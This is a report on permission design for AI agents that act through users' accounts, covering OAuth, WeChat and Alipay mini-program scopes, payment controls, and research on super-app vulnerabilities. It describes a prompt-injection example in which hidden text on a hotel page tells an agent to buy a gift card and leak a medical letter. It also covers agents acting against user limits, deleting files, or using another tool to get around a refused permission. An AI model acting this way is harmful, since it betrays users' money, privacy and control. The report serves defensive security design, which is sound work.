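# Permission design for AI agents acting across payments, health and travel

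## What an agent can do with a person's accounts, and how it goes wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through a person's accounts or tools, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. The term "agent" did not yet have an agreed meaning in 2026, according to the *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. A single general-purpose agent can read its user's email, fill in a web form, pay a bill and book a train. Permission design, a branch of computer security, deals with which of these things the agent may do, who decides, and what record remains afterwards. Most of its ideas are decades older than AI agents, because banks, hospitals and phone makers already had to decide what other companies' software could do with their customers' accounts.

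These agents are now ordinary consumer products. OpenAI's Dots come with a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription and can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Meta's Muse is free for most uses. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) lists similar abilities, plus booking travel and negotiating. In China, WeChat and Alipay each began limited tests of a built-in assistant in June 2026, according to *微信支付宝双双下场*, Huang's (黄) article for the news site Wallstreetcn.

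OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. The Dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. To do this, it needs a way to learn what the user bought and to write to the shop in the user's name.

The running example is a harder errand. A patient has a hospital appointment in another city and $600 to spend on the trip. The agent must read the appointment letter for the date and address, book a return flight at $310 and two hotel nights at $120 each, and pay the total of $550. A competent assistant would finish this in half an hour, but the agent needs some kind of access to a medical record, a payment method and at least three organisations that have no dealings with one another.

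### Three ways into an account

Whatever the route, the patient delegates part of their own authority to the agent, and how much they delegate depends a good deal on which one they use.

The crudest form of access is the user's own login. The agent opens the airline's website and enters the patient's username and password, and from then on the airline's computers treat it as the patient. OpenAI's Dots can do this by filling in website logins saved in the password manager 1Password or in ChatGPT's own equivalent, with the user's permission (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Meta's Muse also uses stored logins, which Meta keeps in secure storage so that the agent can use a password without being able to read it. For payments, Muse can use Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a one-time card number to keep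 the real one hidden.

These precautions protect the password and the card, but they do little to limit what the agent can do once it has logged in, which is roughly anything the patient could do. Engineers knew about this problem before AI agents existed. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), which specifies the most common alternative to sharing a password, lists the problems with giving a password to someone else's software. The software has to store the password. It also gets far too much access, which the owner cannot restrict to some of the data or to a fixed period. The owner cannot cut off one company without changing the password, which cuts off all of them. A break-in at any one company exposes everything behind that password.

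Instead of the patient's password, an agent can use an access token, a string that a service issues to let software act within certain scopes. A scope is a named permission to use particular data or actions, such as "read appointments". If the hospital's patient portal supports OAuth, a standard for granting this kind of access, four parties are involved: the patient, who owns the data; the client, which is the agent's software; an authorization server, which issues tokens; and a resource server, which holds the data.

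1. The agent's software sends the patient's browser to the hospital's authorization server, with a request for the scope "read appointments".
2. The patient logs in there, directly with the hospital, and gets a consent screen that lists the scope.
3. If the patient agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the agent's software with a one-off code.
4. The agent's software proves its own identity to the authorization server, hands over the code, and receives an access token.
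5. The software attaches the token to its request for the letter. The resource server checks that the token is valid and covers the request, and only then releases the letter.

The agent never handles the password. It uses a token that expires, and the hospital may also issue a refresh token, which the agent can use to get a new token with the same or narrower scope. Because each client has its own token, revocation (withdrawing access granted earlier) can cut off one agent without affecting the patient's other apps.

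Tokens and their scopes have two weaknesses. First, a scope is only as narrow as the service makes it. If the hospital offers only "read the whole record", the agent gets the whole record. Second, a token is evidence that the patient once agreed to a kind of action, but not that the patient wants the particular action being requested. For example, an agent with permission to send email can send any email.

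In the third route, a platform acts as go-between. A super-app, such as WeChat or Alipay, hosts many third-party services, called mini-programs, and supplies them with login, payment and user data. Because the platform already has the user's identity and payment details, an assistant built into it can call a mini-program without a separate login. WeChat's assistant does this, although Huang noted that users in the June tests still had to confirm and pay for purchases. The platform can set one policy for all the mini-programs it hosts, but it can do little for a patient whose hospital and airline are not on it.

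### Hijacked, misaligned or just mistaken

Suppose the agent has access to the patient's accounts and starts comparing hotels. One hotel's page contains hidden instructions, in white type on a white background, to buy a $500 gift card and send the appointment letter to an address the patient doesn't know. If the agent obeys, it is a hijacked agent, meaning one that follows an outsider's instructions. The technique, called prompt injection, is to place text in a web page, email or file that an agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction.

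Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its user's request and a hotel's web page as text. It looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against expecting the same fix to work for language models. Developers can try to detect injected text, train models to prioritize real instructions, or mark which parts of the input are data. In the agency's view, all three try to add the distinction between instructions and data to a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the agency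 advises reducing both the likelihood and the impact of an attack, and considering not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

Meta says the likely results of a prompt injection include leaking private data and forcing the agent to take actions on the user's behalf. The injection on the hotel page is meant to do both.

An agent can go wrong without an attacker. A misaligned agent does what its user did not want or would not allow. It might forward the letter to the airline in the hope of a medical discount, though the patient had asked it to keep the letter private. A mistaken agent tries to do what the patient asked but gets something wrong. It might read 03/12 as 12 March when the hospital meant 3 December, and book the wrong week.

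These last two are hard to tell apart in practice. Axios's *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and then watched it delete files from her Mac. The deletion alone does not show whether the agent misunderstood its task or overrode a limit it had understood. Identifying the cause requires an audit trail, a record of what the agent did, on whose authority and based on what information.

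Attacks may well be a rarer cause of failure at present than agents' own mistakes. Google DeepMind (2026) wrote that most of the agent events it flagged came from misinterpretation or overeagerness rather than hostile intent. That finding counts events and doesn't measure harm, and the mix could change quickly once more agents have money to spend. Meta has conceded that Muse "can and will still make mistakes" (quoted in Engadget, *Meta reveals its AI agent*).

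Hard limits are useful in permission design because they block an action without anyone having to diagnose its cause first. If the agent has no means of buying gift cards, the purchase fails whether the agent was following text injected into a hotel's web page, pursuing a goal the patient does not share, or acting on a misread sentence. The cause still matters, because an attacker looks for gaps in the limit and writes the injected text to exploit them, while a mistaken agent finds them by accident.

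The patient's budget illustrates such a gap. A $600 cap on its own would let the $500 gift card through, because the agent compares hotels before it pays for anything and so still has the whole budget when it reads the hidden text. The remaining $100 would not cover the trip. A cap on each payment separately would be worse, since the gift card, flight and hotel would all clear, for a total of $1,050. A cap on total spending would block the gift card only if the agent had already bought the flight, leaving $290. No spending cap would stop the agent from sending the letter, which costs nothing to send.

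### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

The cap does not enforce least privilege, the rule that software should hold only the access its current task needs. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in their 1975 principles for protecting information in shared computers, which security engineers still teach. Here, the rule would let the agent read one letter and pay one airline and one hotel, for the dates in the letter, until the bookings are complete. The agent could not buy a gift card at any price. Saltzer and Schroeder valued the rule chiefly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, which makes it well suited to agents that make mistakes.

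Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object, not only at login. Software that remembers the result of an earlier check has to update it when the authority changes. For an AI agent, this rule calls for an enforcement point, a component outside the AI model that allows or refuses each action before it takes effect. It has to be outside because injected text that can sway the model could also make it ignore any rule that exists only as an instruction. Muse has a similar component called the Sentinel, a separate program that runs on the same machine. Meta states that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval. Meta calls the Sentinel an agent too, so it may be harder to inspect than the small, simple mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind.

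Least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access it needs, is especially hard to apply to general-purpose agents. A program that prints photographs needs the same access next year as it does today, but an agent's task changes several times a day, and often nobody knows the minimum access a job requires until the agent is halfway through it. Designers therefore have to choose between broad standing permissions and many narrow ones that someone must keep granting.

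Checking every access is not enough either, as a classic example without AI shows. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the request and let the compiler overwrite the bills because it had permission to write in that directory.

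The system correctly found that the compiler could write to the billing file, but it didn't check whether the user could. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which it was using. A program with legitimate authority is called a confused deputy when someone without that authority tricks the program into using it for them. Tymshare tried patching the rules, but each exception opened a hole or broke a legitimate program, and the condition for opening a file grew to fourteen logical operators. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their output file, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

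The hotel page attack closely resembles the Tymshare case. The agent has the patient's authority to spend money and send email, so the page's author, who has neither, supplies only the name of a gift card and an address. NCSC also draws this connection and proposes treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The agent's case is worse because Tymshare's compiler had a single exploitable feature, which an engineer could find by reading the code, whereas an agent accepts suggestions in ordinary language about anything it has permission to do.

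### Five answers

Designers have proposed five main ways to keep such an agent within its task. One platform can carry every request between the agent and the services and decide what each of them receives. The user can delegate limited authority through a mandate, a digitally signed statement of limits, such as a maximum price, that the airline and the hotel can verify. Each service can decide which agents to admit and on what terms. The restaurant-booking company Resy, for example, has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios. An enforcement point can check every action against fixed rules. Some designs do this through information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and blocks actions that would send it to destinations not allowed for its label. Finally, a person can approve each consequential step, as Dots and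 Muse already require for purchases.

These approaches differ in who decides (the platform, the user, the service or whoever writes the rules) and where they enforce the decision (inside a super-app, at the airline's checkout, on the machine that runs the agent or on the patient's phone). A designer can combine them, as Meta already does by pairing its Sentinel with user approval.

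## How super-apps grant, scope and revoke third-party access

Tencent introduced mini-programs on WeChat in 2017. An outside company that wants access to a user's identity, location or money must ask WeChat, which decides whether to ask the user, what to release and when to end access. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of super-app security, counted more than 20 platforms that had adopted the same model. In March 2026, mini-programs had 973 million monthly users on WeChat and 644 million on Alipay, according to QuestMobile figures that Huang cites.

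A mini-program usually has a front end that runs inside WeChat on the user's phone and a back end that typically runs on the developer's own server. WeChat controls almost everything the front end can do, but very little of what happens on the back end. Much of what the platform can promise depends on this difference in control.

Suppose the hotel in the patient's errand has a WeChat mini-program. Its access to the patient's data starts well before the patient opens it.

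### Registration and code review

Every WeChat user gives the platform personal details such as a resident ID and a phone number. A company publishing a mini-program may also have to supply its commercial licence, and WeChat can refuse payment calls from developers who have not submitted the required business certificates. Alipay+, which serves partner wallets, similarly limits payments through its *Payment capability* to merchants whose business licence the wallet has verified.

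WeChat then reviews the code. The hotel submits its front end as a package, and users can install mini-programs only from WeChat's own store. Super-apps prohibit "hot updates", in which a mini-program fetches new code after approval, because they would let the hotel run code that hasn't been reviewed. They also remove functions such as JavaScript's eval(), which runs text as code. The hotel must list the web domains its front end will contact, and users can look up the list on the mini-program's "About" page. The list doesn't limit where the hotel's server can forward the data it receives.

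The review also covers privacy declarations. WeChat's *Guidelines on User Privacy Protection for Configuring Mini Programs* warn developers that a new version collecting more user data will fail review unless they update their declaration.

### Login, prompts and identity

The patient is already logged in to WeChat, so opening the hotel's mini-program requires no password. WeChat's *Mini Program login* describes the exchange that replaces the password. The front end requests a login code from WeChat and passes it to the hotel's server. The server sends the code back to WeChat with the mini-program's ID and its AppSecret, a master key that WeChat issued to the developer. WeChat returns an OpenID, which identifies this user in this mini-program, and a session key for protecting user data. The code works once and, according to WeChat's *wx.login(Object object)*, expires after five minutes.

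The code passes through the phone, where an attacker might copy it, but the AppSecret should never leave the server, and both are required. Yang and colleagues describe a similar protection for the tokens that release user data: a malicious mini-program that steals a token from the hotel's mini-program cannot use it, because WeChat ties each token to one mini-program and checks that the ID and the AppSecret match. Both protections depend on developers keeping the AppSecret secret, which some have failed to do.

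WeChat's login sequence resembles the OAuth exchange between the agent and the hospital, but it has no consent screen. The hotel learns only that the same person has come back. Alipay follows OAuth more closely. In its *User authorization*, the super-app displays a consent page for one or more scopes, and the mini-program exchanges the resulting code for a long-term access token. Alipay also has a silent mode that skips the page and yields only a user ID, but Alipay advises developers against using this mode.

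The hotel needs the patient's location to guide them from the station, and WeChat requires a scope for this. WeChat's *To grant authorization* lists 14 scopes, including the camera, microphone, Bluetooth and step counts, although some no longer trigger a prompt. The hotel cannot redesign WeChat's prompt, but it writes the explanation of why it wants the data. WeChat does not prompt again after the patient answers. Later calls go through if the patient agreed, and if the patient refused, they fail until the patient changes the setting.

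These scopes are narrower than a shared password but still fairly broad. WeChat separates precise from approximate location and has another scope for background tracking. But the precise-location scope covers both a single reading and continuous updates, and it lasts until the user withdraws it or deletes the mini-program. A patient who grants this scope once to find the hotel's entrance has also allowed the mini-program to track their position whenever it is open.

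Besides approving individual scopes, the user has to accept the mini-program's privacy terms, which is a broader form of consent. The sample code in WeChat's *Privacy Policy Development Guide* shows that one tap on "agree" unlocks every privacy-related function the developer has declared, such as recording sound and reading the clipboard. Recording sound also has its own scope, which triggers a second prompt. The clipboard is not on the scope list, so that tap may be the only time the user is asked to consent to clipboard access.

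To share a phone number, the patient taps a button in the mini-program and agrees. The hotel's server then receives a separate code, which it can exchange for the number once, within five minutes, according to WeChat's *Mobile phone number rapid verification component*. WeChat also has stricter rules about who may ask for the number. Older WeChat documentation, quoted in *小程序如何获取用户绑定的手机号*, a post on the developer site Juejin, restricts the function to verified organisations. WeChat reserved the right to withdraw it permanently from mini-programs that drew many complaints or asked for numbers unnecessarily.

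Real-name identity data is even more sensitive. Alipay's *User authorization* guide for Claro, a telecoms company that uses Alipay's mini-program technology, defines a scope for "know your customer" data. This scope combines the user's name and identity-document number with their phone number, email address and delivery addresses, so a hotel that needs only the name and document number would get the rest too. The user normally has to consent, but for Claro's mini-programs a platform administrator can allow access to all of this data in silent mode, without the user being asked.

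### Payment on the host's own screen

Super-apps control payment more tightly than any other third-party access. A hotel can request a payment through its mini-program but cannot complete it. When a patient books two nights, for example, the hotel's server creates an order for $240, and the mini-program prompts the super-app to open its checkout. On Alipay+, the user confirms the payee and amount there, and the wallet then notifies the hotel's server.

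A confirmation on the checkout page applies to one payee and one amount, so it is much closer to what the patient wants to authorise than an access token, which covers a whole kind of action. This safeguard depends on the patient reading the page.

### The thirteen mechanisms

Yang and colleagues sorted super-apps' defences into 13 mechanisms and grouped them by the assumption each relies on. The "adopted" mechanisms come from phones and the web with little change and should be about as strong as they were there. The "isolated" ones assume the platform can keep each mini-program away from functions and data that belong to others. The "vetted" ones assume the platform will spot bad developers and bad code.

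| Mechanism | What it does | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Permission mechanism | Asks the user before releasing data such as location | Adopted |
| Sandboxing | Gives each mini-program its own separate storage | Adopted |
| Mandatory secure communication | Blocks unencrypted traffic between a released mini-program and its server | Adopted |
| Role-based access control | Gives ordinary developers fewer rights than administrators over data in the platform's cloud | Adopted |
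| API restriction | Removes dangerous functions and reserves others for approved developers or the platform itself | Isolated |
| Data encryption | Protects phone numbers and similar data on the way to the developer's server | Isolated |
| Token-based service access | Replaces passwords with tokens, typically short-lived, that the platform can limit to certain scopes | Isolated |
| User token isolation | Makes one mini-program's token useless to another | Isolated |
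| Cross-mini-program allowlisting | Lets a mini-program reject data from unexpected senders | Vetted |
| Designated distribution channel | Keeps out mini-programs, and later changes to them, that have not passed review | Vetted |
| Domain allowlisting | Limits the web addresses a mini-program can contact | Vetted |
| Code vetting | Checks each package before release | Vetted |
| Account protection | Checks identities at registration and suspends suspicious accounts | Vetted |

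AI agents probably cause the most difficulty for the "vetted" group, because a reviewer can check the hotel's code before release, but nobody can predict exactly what a language model will do with the text on the hotel's page.

### Taking access back

After the trip, the patient may want to end the hotel's access to their data. WeChat's *Weixin Mini Program User Privacy Protection Guidelines*, a template that developers fill in, sets out different steps for different data. To stop access to location, the patient opens the mini-program's settings and taps "don't allow". To have a phone number deleted, the patient finds it in a list of information the mini-program has obtained and taps "notify the developer to delete", and the developer promises to delete it.

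The difference comes from where the data is stored. WeChat can stop releasing new location readings because they come through its own app. The phone number is already on the hotel's server, so WeChat can only pass on a request. Past location readings are on that server too, but the standard text includes no button for them, so the patient has to contact the developer directly.

According to WeChat's *User Authorization*, deleting a mini-program clears all records of both grants and refusals. A patient who refused to share a location, deleted the mini-program and later reopened it could therefore see the same prompt again. Deletion does not change anything on the hotel's server.

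Alipay can permanently withdraw a mini-program's right to request authorisation if the developer handles authorisation unreasonably or exceeds the agreed scope. Super-apps can also suspend or ban accounts for fraud or for tampering with network traffic. Each super-app has only one store, so a banned developer has no other way to reach users inside the app.

Even after a ban, a developer keeps any data it has already copied. The platform's remaining leverage is commercial, because a hotel that wants to keep reaching WeChat's users has a good reason to honour deletion requests. However, WeChat would struggle to check whether the hotel had deleted the data.

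### Letting an assistant call mini-programs

In June 2026, WeChat extended this system to its own AI assistant for developers who opted in. Cheng (2026) reported in *WeChat opens AI ecosystem to developers* that WeChat had introduced an automatic mode and a developer mode, both still in internal testing. In automatic mode, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, WeChat can read a mini-program's source code during review and work out for itself how its AI should operate the pages. In developer mode, the developer builds functions that the AI can call after WeChat has evaluated and reviewed them.

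A developer can turn on both modes or neither. If both are off, WeChat's AI cannot recommend or call the mini-program, but the existing service works as before. According to Caixin's *微信智能体将能调取小程序完成交易和服务* (2026), the first companies to test it included the delivery and local-services platform Meituan, the travel agencies Ctrip and Tongcheng, and the ride-hailing company Didi. Booking the patient's flight and hotel would therefore be among the first tasks the system could handle.

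WeChat's developer documentation illustrates developer mode with an order for a latte with less sugar:

1. WeChat's model loads the coffee shop's "skill", a package of functions the shop has written, and picks the one that creates an order.
2. The WeChat app on the user's phone runs that function in a separate environment. The function logs the user in with the usual code, and the shop's server creates the order.
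3. The app shows the order on a card, and the user taps "confirm payment".
4. The model picks the shop's payment function, which gets the payment details from the shop's server and opens WeChat Pay's checkout.
5. The app shows the user whether the payment went through.

The developer writes a set of functions, each limited to a fixed list of calls. The model chooses which function to use, but the app on the phone runs it and so enforces these limits outside the model. Hidden text in a hotel listing might cause the model to pick the wrong room, but it should not be able to make the app run a function the developer didn't write or take money without opening the checkout.

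WeChat's *API 支持列表*, its table of permitted calls, originally let functions that the model invokes log in, obtain a location or phone number, request payments, open the address picker and change settings. On 3 July, WeChat removed 20 calls from those functions, according to its changelog, including the ones for payments, addresses, choosing files, scanning codes and opening settings. Login, location and phone-number calls were not removed. Developers can now make the 20 calls only from an on-screen card or from an ordinary mini-program page to which the AI hands over. Most of these calls open something that the user has to look at, so the change moves them to where the user is more likely to be looking.

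WeChat also closes the assistant's session after 30 minutes in the background and starts a new one next time. This should limit how long an injected instruction can stay in the model's context, but the user can no longer see the conversation once the session ends and so loses a record they might want later. Since late June, WeChat has let developers trace and replay the AI conversations of a mini-program's developers and testers for debugging, which falls well short of an audit trail for customers.

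### Separate money for agents

TMTPost's *微信支付上线面向AI智能体的“AI专属卡”，WorkBuddy接入* describes a card for AI agents that WeChat Pay launched on 17 June. The card gives agents that run outside WeChat a way to pay. The user opens it inside their WeChat balance and can move money on or off it at any time. The agent never gets the account password and cannot draw on the main account, and the user has to confirm each payment on a phone.

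WorkBuddy, Tencent's desktop assistant, was the first agent to use the card. Caixin's *微信支付打通AI智能体 餐饮团购交易闭环* (2026) describes it as similar to OpenClaw, the agent Summer Yue had given access to her email. WeChat Pay promised to admit other agents that met its standards, and TechNode's *WeChat Pay expands AI AgentPay Card to DeepSeek Harness and OpenClaw* (2026) reports that by September the card worked with both of those agents. The card could pay for more than 700 "Pay Skills", paid services listed on Tencent's SkillHub.

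The card would limit the patient's losses to its balance. If it holds $600, a hijacked agent cannot spend the patient's savings, but, as with any $600 cap, it would still have enough to buy the $500 gift card. That purchase might be stopped because the gift card seller doesn't accept the card or because the patient refuses to approve the payment, though people may not always catch a bad payment when asked to approve it. None of these controls protects the appointment letter.

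Alipay has described its plans in less detail. When it released an AI version of its app in June, it stressed that it had not handed asset management to AI, according to a Caixin headline. In September it announced a wallet agent to help users manage AI payments, according to TechNode's *Alipay to launch an AI wallet agent for trusted AI payments* (2026). The agent is to support recurring purchases, assisted booking and three payment types, called Vibe Pay, Skill Pay and Machine Pay. Alipay's parent, Ant Group, has a framework called KYA that covers an agent's identity, intent, authorisation and behaviour.

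Those four headings go further than WeChat's card, at least on paper. A check on intent might catch the gift card, which a balance would not. But it is hard to establish what the user intended when the only account of it may come from the agent. TechNode reports no method for doing this, nor any spending limits.

### One gatekeeper

The main argument for this design is scale, because a patient cannot investigate every hotel and a small hotel cannot build a good permission system. The platform can check the hotel's licence, review its code, show the same prompt that every other mini-program uses, keep the payment on the platform's own screen and ban the hotel if it cheats. The patient also has one familiar place to find the controls.

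Central control lets a super-app correct a permission rule for every mini-program at once, which matters a good deal while designers are still learning how agents fail. In the July changelog, WeChat stopped allowing functions the model invokes to open payments directly, and that one notice applied to every mini-program in the programme. If each hotel and airline had its own arrangement with each agent, a similar correction would take hundreds of separate decisions, and some companies would never make it.

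WeChat gives the hospital and the hotel different OpenIDs for the same patient, which makes it harder for them to link their records. But WeChat issues both identifiers and processes the payments, so it is well placed to work out that someone who opened a hospital's mini-program then booked a room nearby. Patients therefore have to place a great deal of trust in WeChat, even though the design gives them some protection from smaller companies.

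A super-app can also favour its own services. Yang and colleagues found that WeChat had undocumented functions intended only for Tencent's own mini-programs, including one that searches a user's friend list. The silent access to identity data on Claro's platform is a similar privilege. An AI assistant gives the platform a more valuable privilege, control over which service the user sees. Huang expects developers to compete to be the service the AI calls first, and suggests that platforms may sell recommendations instead of advertising space. WeChat's assistant relies mainly on WeLM, a model built by the WeChat team, so the same company ranks the hotels and handles the login and payment.

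WeChat replies that developers can choose whether to join the programme, which it announced as fully respecting their rights and choices. A hotel that stays out keeps its existing mini-program. Huang adds that mini-program developers have less to lose than independent app developers, because they already accept the platform's control over search, payment and distribution in exchange for customers. Opening the payment card to OpenClaw and DeepSeek Harness also gives users some choice of agent.

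Voluntary participation addresses complaints about compulsion better than complaints about favouritism. A hotel can decide whether to join but cannot control how the assistant ranks it, and a hotel that stays out will lose more business if customers stop looking for hotels themselves. Huang also asks whether the platform, the model or the developer is responsible when the AI makes a bad recommendation. On WeChat, the same company owns the platform and the main model.

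## How third-party access in super-apps has been abused

A super-app is supposed to ensure that a mini-program gets only what its scopes allow, that nobody else can log in as the patient, that reviewers have checked the code, and that one mini-program cannot read another's data. Researchers have tested all four protections on live platforms, mostly WeChat, and found failures in each. Most of their figures count mini-programs with exploitable flaws, probably a much larger group than those that have been exploited. Misconduct is harder to measure because outsiders can't see what happens on a developer's server.

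### Gaps in the scopes

A location permission protects users only if every function that can reveal their location checks it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Small Leak Will Sink Many Ships*, tested more than 2,580 functions on nine platforms, including WeChat, Alipay, QQ, TikTok and Baidu, and found at least one permission flaw on every platform. Tencent's QQ required permission for its ordinary location function but not for some map functions that returned the same coordinates. Alipay's city picker returned the user's latitude and longitude once they chose the suggested city, even to a mini-program with no location permission. In one version of Alipay, a mini-program received the contents of the clipboard before the user had tapped either "reject" or "allow".

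Revoking permissions also worked poorly on some platforms. On ByteDance's apps, which include TikTok, a mini-program kept its permissions after the user deleted it. UnionPay's settings page left out the location, camera and microphone permissions, so users could not withdraw them. Some Alipay mini-programs could still show a user's ID number after the user had cancelled the authorisation, deleted the mini-program and later returned, even though the settings page was empty by then.

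The researchers warned the companies several months before submitting their paper, and several platforms patched flaws in the meantime. Two of the flaws have CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The tests used personal developer accounts, so they left out the 4.6% of functions that platforms reserve for organisations. These include some of the most sensitive functions, such as obtaining a phone number.

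Patching individual functions did not fix the problem. *Uncovering API-Scope Misalignment in the App-in-App Ecosystem* (2025) introduced ScopeChecker, a tool that uses Android's permission rules to work out which scope each function should require. A language model then writes code to call the function, and the tool compares the expected scope with the one the super-app actually requires. It found 38 mismatched functions across leading super-apps, including WeChat, Baidu and TikTok. Of more than 42,000 mini-programs, 51% had at least one mismatch. A hotel's mini-program can call a badly guarded function for a legitimate reason, so the 51% figure does not measure data theft. The super-app companies and a Chinese vulnerability database confirmed nine of the reported flaws, one of them high-risk.

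Both studies point to the same weakness in platforms, which attach permissions to a list of functions and then forget to update it. A more reliable design would attach the permission check to the data, so that any function returning coordinates has to pass it. Agent designers face this choice whenever they add a tool. If a patient has refused "read location" but the agent also has "find hotels near me", the refusal may do little to protect the patient's location. An agent looking for another way to finish its task could use the second tool to get around the refusal, without anyone intending harm.

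### Mistaken identity

The login exchange between a mini-program and WeChat is sound if the developer's server handles its part correctly, but many servers don't. *Mini-Programs, Mega-Problems* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces MiniAuth, a tool that opens a mini-program, logs in with a test account and monitors the traffic. Of the 44,273 WeChat and 2,721 Baidu mini-programs it tested, about 10,800 used the platform's login, and MiniAuth found 1,834 misuses among them.

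The most common mistake, with 1,201 cases on WeChat, was sending the session key to the user's phone. The key is supposed to stay on the developer's server, because anyone who holds it can forge or alter the encrypted data that the server trusts. In another 257 WeChat cases, the server accepted a permanent user identifier as proof of login, and in 282 it accepted a phone number sent as plain text. All three are much the same error, because the server checks which user a message names but not whether the platform has just authenticated that user.

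In a mini-program for hiring drivers, someone who knew a customer's phone number could have seen that customer's past bookings and placed orders in their name. The affected services also included banks and health care.

Zhang, Hou and colleagues report misuse in 13.8% of the WeChat mini-programs that used the login and 45.4% of the Baidu ones. The Baidu figure conflicts with their own breakdown, which lists 94 misuses on Baidu. Those could affect at most 94 of 641 mini-programs, or 14.7%. The researchers also checked a random sample by hand and found misuse in two of the 27 Baidu mini-programs that used the login. Baidu's developers may therefore be no worse than WeChat's.

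Tencent and Baidu also made a mistake by using part of the secret session key as a second value, which is sent unencrypted alongside the encrypted data. On Baidu, the researchers could recover the rest of the key for about $2.74 of computing time. Tencent's key was longer and resisted the attack. Tencent has fixed the flaw, while Baidu confirmed it and was still working on a fix.

Both companies acknowledged the reports of developers' mistakes but said third-party mini-programs were outside the scope of their direct response. The researchers then emailed 556 developers and got no replies. Ninety days later, they checked 11 confirmed cases and found that several had effective fixes, while others had superficial ones or none. WeChat's review searches submitted code for the session key by name, but one developer had renamed it "sk" in the WeChat version and left the original name in the Baidu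 version.

WeChat can fix its own functions for every mini-program at once, but it could not make a hotel's server check a login properly. A hotel that takes bookings from AI agents must also decide what evidence shows that an agent is acting for a particular person on a particular request. A name and a phone number are not enough. The same question arises with cloud storage, where a mini-program may keep many users' files in one place. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Shi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examines insecure handling of such files on storage that super-apps provide, with home addresses and medical records as examples.

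### Leaked master keys

An attacker can also impersonate a mini-program by obtaining its AppSecret, the master key that the developer's server uses to call WeChat's servers. *Measuring the Leakage and Exploitability of Authentication Secrets in Super-apps* (Baskaran et al., 2023) analysed 110,993 WeChat mini-programs collected in 2021. In 36,425 of them (32.8%), the developer had written the AppSecret into the front-end code, which outsiders can extract. Only 112 of 10,000 Baidu mini-programs had the same problem. Depending on the mini-program, someone with the secret could read customers' information, send them phishing links or take the service down.

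WeChat's documentation told developers to keep the secret on their servers. Zhang, Yang and Lin (2023) found that several well-known mini-programs had left it in their front-end code, and attributed this to developers not realising that the front end couldn't be trusted. WeChat also let developers restrict use of the secret to a list of internet addresses, but only 33 of the 110,993 mini-programs had turned this option on.

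WeChat later began to reject new submissions with a secret in the code, which Baskaran and colleagues confirmed by submitting one. But when they rechecked the 36,425 secrets already exposed, 36,293 (99.6%) still worked. WeChat had a reason not to cancel them all at once, because doing so would probably have broken many working services, but leaving them active did not help those services' customers.

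Alipay avoided the problem by having its mini-programs obtain access tokens with a temporary authorisation code, so this exchange has no permanent secret for a developer to publish. For agents, a similar design seems better than another warning in the documentation. A long-lived key held by an agent's software can leak through code, logs or an injected instruction to reveal it, and withdrawing it later may break everything that depends on it.

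### Too many requests and too little explanation

A platform can enforce its scopes correctly and still let mini-programs pester people into granting permissions. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *MiniChecker*, looked for abusive permission requests, such as pop-ups that appear on the homepage, cover other content, or repeat in a loop. Their tool flagged 3,866 of 20,000 mini-programs. About 18% of its detections on a test set were wrong, so the true number may be somewhat lower. The figure counts mini-programs that made abusive requests, not those that collected more data than they needed. The team included staff from Tencent and Alipay's parent, Ant Group. They blamed flaws in the permission mechanism as well as developers, and shared their findings with several platforms.

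If an agent can answer permission prompts itself, a hotel can no longer wear the patient down with repeated pop-ups, but the agent may grant access just to complete the booking. The designer has to decide which prompts the agent may answer and how often it may bring the same one back to the patient.

Early mini-programs often did not ask for users' consent. Sixth Tone's *China's 'Mini Apps' Have Big Privacy Issues, Report Says* describes a 2020 audit in which a research centre at the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily examined 52 widely used mini-programs on WeChat, Alipay, the news app Toutiao and other platforms. Only one asked users to agree to its privacy terms, and many treated logging in as agreement. A quarter shared user data with third parties.

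The sample was small, and WeChat's review now covers privacy declarations, but declarations are only useful if they are accurate. *Do as You Say* (2024) started with 100,000 WeChat mini-programs, extracted 3,369 that had privacy policies, and compared each policy with what the code did. Only 11 matched. A mismatch can mean that the code collects data the policy doesn't declare, or that the policy declares data the code doesn't use. Zhang, Hou and colleagues noticed that developers often declare more data than they use, to be on the safe side with platforms and the law. A patient reading such a policy learns little about what data the hotel will take.

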